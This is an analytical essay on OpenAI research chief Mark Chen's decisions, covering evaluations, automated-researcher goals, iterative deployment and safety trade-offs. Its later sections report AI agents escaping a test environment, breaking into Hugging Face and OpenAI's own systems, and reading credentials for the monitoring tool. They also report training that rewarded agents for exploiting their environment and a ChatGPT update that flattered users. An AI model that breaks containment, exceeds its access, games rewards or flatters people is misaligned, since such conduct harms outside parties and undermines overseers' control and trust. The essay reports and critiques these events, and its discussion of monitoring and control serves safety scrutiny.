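His main remedy is to have one team write the tests and another train the models. The test writers then succeed by finding things the models cannot do, so they have no reason to write easy tests. He also wants a steady supply of new tests, some from outside organisations, because he thinks a test stops being good once it is public. Coding agents now let one person build a high-quality test quickly, which helps maintain that supply.

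Separating the teams removes an obvious conflict of interest, but both still work for Chen, and he and Pachocki steer what the tests cover. Outside partners do not fully solve this either. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, for example, but OpenAI paid for it and could see much of it. Tests that OpenAI neither funds nor sees would be more convincing.

### From intern to automated researcher

Chen and Pachocki would most like to judge models by the discoveries they make. In September 2025 they said the main goal of OpenAI's research was to build an automated researcher that could find new ideas, both in their own field of machine learning and in other sciences. They measured progress partly by how long a model could reason productively by itself, which they put at about one to five hours at the time.

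The Decoder quotes Pachocki as saying that models which do autonomous research and produce commercial results are nearest to what he "previously emotionally thought of as AGI". His idea of AGI is narrower than the usual one, because a system could be a good researcher and still be poor at many office jobs. It is also more demanding, since most people never make a scientific discovery. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly chose a financial measure instead, a return of $100 billion.

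In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki said in a spring 2026 interview that the two differ in how long the system can work alone and how precisely someone has to specify the task. An intern can test a particular idea for improving a model. A full researcher could act on an instruction as vague as "Go solve alignment". He did not expect any system to be able to do that in 2026.

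Chen thinks people have little time left to contribute big ideas to AI research. When his interviewer asked in June 2026 whether the field still needed completely new bets, he said there were some, "but probably not that many". He expected models to produce more of the innovations themselves soon, and thought the important question was whether people had any big ideas left to contribute before then. "I think the window is small," he said, though OpenAI was still trying some fairly significant ideas. He did not commit to a number of breakthroughs still needed for AGI, but he was "pretty sure it'll work".

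In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal it had set, according to its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its humans had worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used over $7,000. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements.

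Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 figure as days of "research output", but it measures how long agents run, including time spent on bad ideas. With an eight-hour workday, it comes to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. OpenAI warned that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had far more computing power to run them on.

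Over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction, but it is far from working on a project alone for a month. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. That share may understate the agents' influence on planning, because a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence, but OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities.

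OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told Palazzolo, a reporter for The Information, that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. But companies also hire interns to train future researchers.

### Proofs and open-ended research

Mathematics has long guided OpenAI's work on reasoning. Pachocki calls it a "North Star" because a mathematical problem can be as hard as one likes and still have a definite answer. In March 2026 Chen discussed the future of mathematics with the mathematician Terence Tao at a workshop in Los Angeles (IPAM, *Terence Tao and Mark Chen*, 2026). According to Particle.news' *Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen Detail AI's Leap in Math*, Chen reported that models could work alone for longer and made up far fewer facts, so mathematicians could rely on them to write code, search the literature and check lemmas, the small intermediate results that people often don't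 write out. Tao said that research was moving towards an industrial model, with defined roles and machines taking over computation. Both saw mathematics as a low-risk place to develop reasoning for later use in fields such as biology.

That reasoning may not carry over to AI research as quickly. As with Codex's programs, making many attempts helps most when a machine can pick out the right one. Proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a formal proof, can do this with little computation, but nothing similar exists for a new training method. Researchers have to test the method by training models, which is expensive, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Because they can run only a few serious trials, they need to choose well which ideas to test. They also need honest reports, since no automatic checker will reject an exaggerated write-up of an experiment,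 and it can waste a team's next month.

With a famous conjecture, mathematicians also already have the question and know that settling it would matter. Much of research consists of finding such a question.

The difference shrinks on long problems, because a year's work on a theorem is open-ended too. Pachocki thinks the two difficulties are the same, since both require a model to learn to judge partial progress. In the interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, he said internal models had already contributed some minor but useful ideas to OpenAI's research, though he called these contributions very small compared with what he expects.

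The evidence so far is stronger for OpenAI's claim to have an intern than for its 2028 target. That matters for how Chen allocates compute now. If models soon learn to choose good questions, OpenAI loses little by pursuing only a dozen projects, because the models can later try the ideas it neglected. If they take much longer, the risky work that Tworek found hard to do at OpenAI will have been worth more than Chen's small window implies.

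## Safety trade-offs and the agent break-ins of 2026

Chen also has to weigh research speed against safety and decide when a model is ready for people outside the company. In 2025 he thought OpenAI learned the most about a model by releasing it.

### Learning from release

Chen explained this view in a July 2025 podcast from OpenAI (2025), with Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. One of his examples was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The night before, Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions, and Chen recalls that perhaps five of the answers were acceptable. OpenAI seriously considered not launching, but went ahead. Turley wondered on the first day whether the dashboard was broken, and by the fourth he had decided that the product would change the world. Chen said people who build a model get used to its abilities so quickly that they struggle to see it as an outsider would.

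OpenAI calls the resulting policy iterative deployment, which means releasing models early, watching what people do with them and fixing what goes wrong. Chen argued that models become more useful gradually, so there is no obvious moment to wait for. He also considered user feedback integral to safety, and said that OpenAI loses some of that feedback with every delay. He said "that's fine" if the company needs to revert something.

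In spring 2025 OpenAI had to do that, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Chen traced the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which OpenAI trains the model towards answers that users would give a thumbs up. People enjoy praise, so training that gives this signal too much weight teaches the model to praise them. Chen said a small fraction of heavy users had noticed the flattery, and that OpenAI caught it early and took it as seriously as it should have.

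The episode only partly supports his policy. Users exposed the fault, but their approval had also helped cause it. The Codex paper had warned in 2021 about models trained to win approval.

Turley and Chen also discussed how much freedom to give users. Turley recalled that OpenAI was very cautious when he joined. Before it let people upload images to ChatGPT, staff debated graying out every face so that the model could not insult people or guess things about them. Turley said he preferred to allow faces, since people might want advice on a haircut, and then study the harms. He wanted to reserve worst-case thinking for severe dangers such as biological weapons. Chen added that OpenAI had learned from many rounds of releases what users can and can't do, and so felt confident loosening restrictions.

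This approach suits mistakes that users notice and the company can reverse, such as flattery. It offers little protection against an agent that breaks into another company's computers during an internal test, because no users are watching and OpenAI cannot undo the intrusion by restoring an older model.

### Research "at all costs"

In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Chen described OpenAI's spirit as being to advance AGI research "at all costs, and do it in a safe way ...". These aims conflict whenever safety takes time or computing power.

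OpenAI had already struggled with that conflict. In 2023 it set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

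By 2026, one of Chen's three main research groups handled both alignment and post-training. This arrangement keeps alignment researchers close to the models the company ships, but it doesn't include a promised share of computing power like the superalignment team's.

### The break-ins and the pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in internal testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and also gained extensive access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said in its technical report that the main model was an internal prototype it had not intended to release, and that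 the models lacked the cyber safeguards it puts on its products.

OpenAI then paused frontier training efforts in August and shifted resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In late September the company announced that it had paused training of its latest models, and a spokesperson said training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards.

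### Chen's defence

*MIT Technology Review* published an interview with Chen on 30 September, with his remark "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot" in the headline. According to the summary in *Media Monitor*, he called the hacks accidents that happened while OpenAI was testing experimental models. *Media Monitor* also quotes him saying "I do kind of reject the premise" that a company with visible impacts in the world is therefore not training safe and aligned models.

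He has a point, because a company that tests a lot and publishes its accidents will look worse than one that does neither. But OpenAI did not disclose all of these accidents voluntarily. Its agents had also swarmed a German wiki, which OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose. Outside researchers documented the episode, according to Fortune (2026). The Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system.

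OpenAI's own findings also count against him. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A model that has learned to look for such exploits has an alignment problem wherever OpenAI runs it, and a stronger test environment would only contain that problem.

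### Was it one cluster?

Chen said the known cases came from one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and the same flawed test procedures, which OpenAI has since dropped. If so, the successive public disclosures were about the same failure.

The dates mostly fit. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) places the German episode in May. News of the Australian breach emerged in the week before the interview was published, and OpenAI had taken 84 days to report it, so the breach must have happened by the first days of July.

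However, on the day MIT Technology Review interviewed Chen, OpenAI published a report on another incident. Agents had reached the public internet when they were not meant to, for the first time since OpenAI took what it called preventive measures. This incident may have been much less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, but it shows that dropping the old procedures had not ended the escapes. OpenAI was also still reviewing logs of agent activity back to January 2026, so Chen could speak only about the cases it had found so far.

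The word "accident" is a fair description of intent, but it understates how much warning OpenAI had. In late May an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

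Two employees had reportedly warned the company even before that. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about their emails to top executives. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, wants the management replaced. The only recipient *Media Monitor* names is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so it is unclear whether Chen saw the warnings. Still, Chen runs the research teams, and his job is to settle trade-offs like this one between schedule and safety.

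### Monitoring

Chen said OpenAI now monitors all training runs, whereas it previously monitored only deployed models. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in July.

In October, OpenAI described the new arrangement more exactly in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced models. This is narrower than "all training runs" because it leaves out pretraining and weaker models. Leaving out pretraining is reasonable, since a model that is only learning to predict text has no tools to misuse. The capability threshold is more worrying, because the new rule would not have covered the Hugging Face prototype if that prototype was weaker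 than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's written rule covers evaluations, which Chen's phrase does not. Covering evaluations may be the most important part of the rule, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time.

In June, the monitoring tool raised an alert and people let the test continue, so better coverage would not have been enough. The agents also found credentials for the tool among 956 stored secrets they read inside OpenAI. A monitoring tool needs protection from the agents it monitors, and the staff who receive its alerts need the authority to stop an expensive test. Chen said OpenAI had set up clearer communication and faster handoffs between research and security, which should help.

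Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the firings to the incident. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's audit, said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

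OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. In a letter that bears on Chen's claim, the three also urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its advanced models closely, and said they feared it would use their dismissal to cut back METR's access. That has not happened so far. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to place assessors in the company. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The outside review of the Hugging Face incident had been much more restricted, because OpenAI limited it to roughly the week of the breach and excluded the compromise of its own infrastructure.

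### Five to ten percent

Chen said that OpenAI moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing how much safety work received before. It also includes monitoring, which OpenAI needs just to run its agents responsibly. Watching a model for bad behaviour is different from finding out how to train a better one, and a company could devote much more computing to monitoring without making any progress on training.

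The share is smaller than the fifth that OpenAI promised the superalignment team. But that promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, and the company has far more now, so Chen's percentage probably supports much more research.

### Whether to stay at the frontier

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have all called for AI development to slow. Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI would not take itself far off the frontier, and that it aimed to set a norm for the industry.

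His best argument concerns open models, which anyone can download and modify. Perrigo reported a widespread view that they trail the best closed models by three to six months. Chen expects open models with the abilities of the Hugging Face agents, which somebody has deliberately misaligned, and thinks the world must prepare for them. If they are coming anyway, a careful company that drops out removes one source of defence without removing the danger. He had made a related argument in Tokyo on 16 June, according to his CEOInterviews profile. Models that find security holes are "dual-use", he said, and defenders can use them to find the holes before attackers do. (An internal team had by then already seen OpenAI's models reach the internet, though Chen may not have known.)

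Whether this argument works depends largely on why the open models are only months behind. If their makers learn from the frontier companies, by copying methods or training on their models' answers, then slowing OpenAI would slow them too and give defenders more time. Defenders would gain much less time if those makers can advance by themselves. Chen credited DeepSeek with finding some of o1's core ideas independently, which supports his side, but OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on its outputs. The makers probably do both, so slowing down would gain some time but less than its supporters hope.

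Pachocki argued in *An Alien Mind* that the fundamental challenge of alignment is generalization. Training teaches a model values in the situations its developers can construct. The problem gets harder as models become more capable, because they work with higher-level concepts and in situations increasingly unlike their training, where they may fail to apply those values. He wants models to have honesty, integrity and a love for humanity that hold up in such situations. He called for the industry to slow down, and in Constantin's summary, he thinks no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed.

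This is a stronger argument for slowing down than the break-ins alone. A company can repair a test environment in weeks, but nobody knows how long it will take to make values generalise reliably. Models are also doing more of the research, so the time available for that work could shrink quickly.

Chen and Pachocki can both be right if every company slows together. In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits that would use perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

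(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies split text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison would have to correct for that and use the same private text for every model.

The advantage of limiting perplexity is that it measures the model itself, whereas a limit on training computation would weaken as companies learned to get more from each chip. But, as Chen told Arm, a model's accuracy at predicting text doesn't reveal which abilities will come with it. Reinforcement learning also improves a model's abilities without necessarily improving its predictions, as it did for o1 in mathematics. A perplexity limit would therefore restrain pretraining but largely miss reinforcement learning, the main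 advance of the past two years, unless companies also tested what models can do.

They would also need a way to enforce it. In September President Trump and technology executives agreed on a framework for companies to regulate themselves, with controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Elon Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework".

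OpenAI has shown that it will give up something for safety. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. This is the best evidence in Chen's favour, because OpenAI acted on the test results even though it had a product nearly ready and faced strong competitors. The sacrifice was limited, though, as a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

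David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The events before the break-ins support Robinson's criticism. Employees sent warnings and a tool raised an alert, but the people who could have stopped the tests let them continue. More computing power for safety would not have changed those decisions. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI's leaders now take bad results more seriously, at least when the public is watching.

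### Existential risk

According to the summary in *Media Monitor*, Chen also rejected the idea that people have to live with some existential risk from AI (a chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe). He said OpenAI was now concentrating on the benefits of AI, such as finding new drugs and materials. The summary does not make clear whether he meant that people should refuse such a risk or that developers can eliminate it.

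If he meant that people should refuse to accept the risk, his standard is stricter than that of most people who want to slow down, and it is hard to meet while staying near the frontier before the alignment problem is solved. If he meant that developers can eliminate the risk, he needs evidence that a model's values will hold in situations nobody has tested. Monitoring can catch a model that misbehaves, but good behavior in monitored tests cannot establish how a much smarter model would act outside them.
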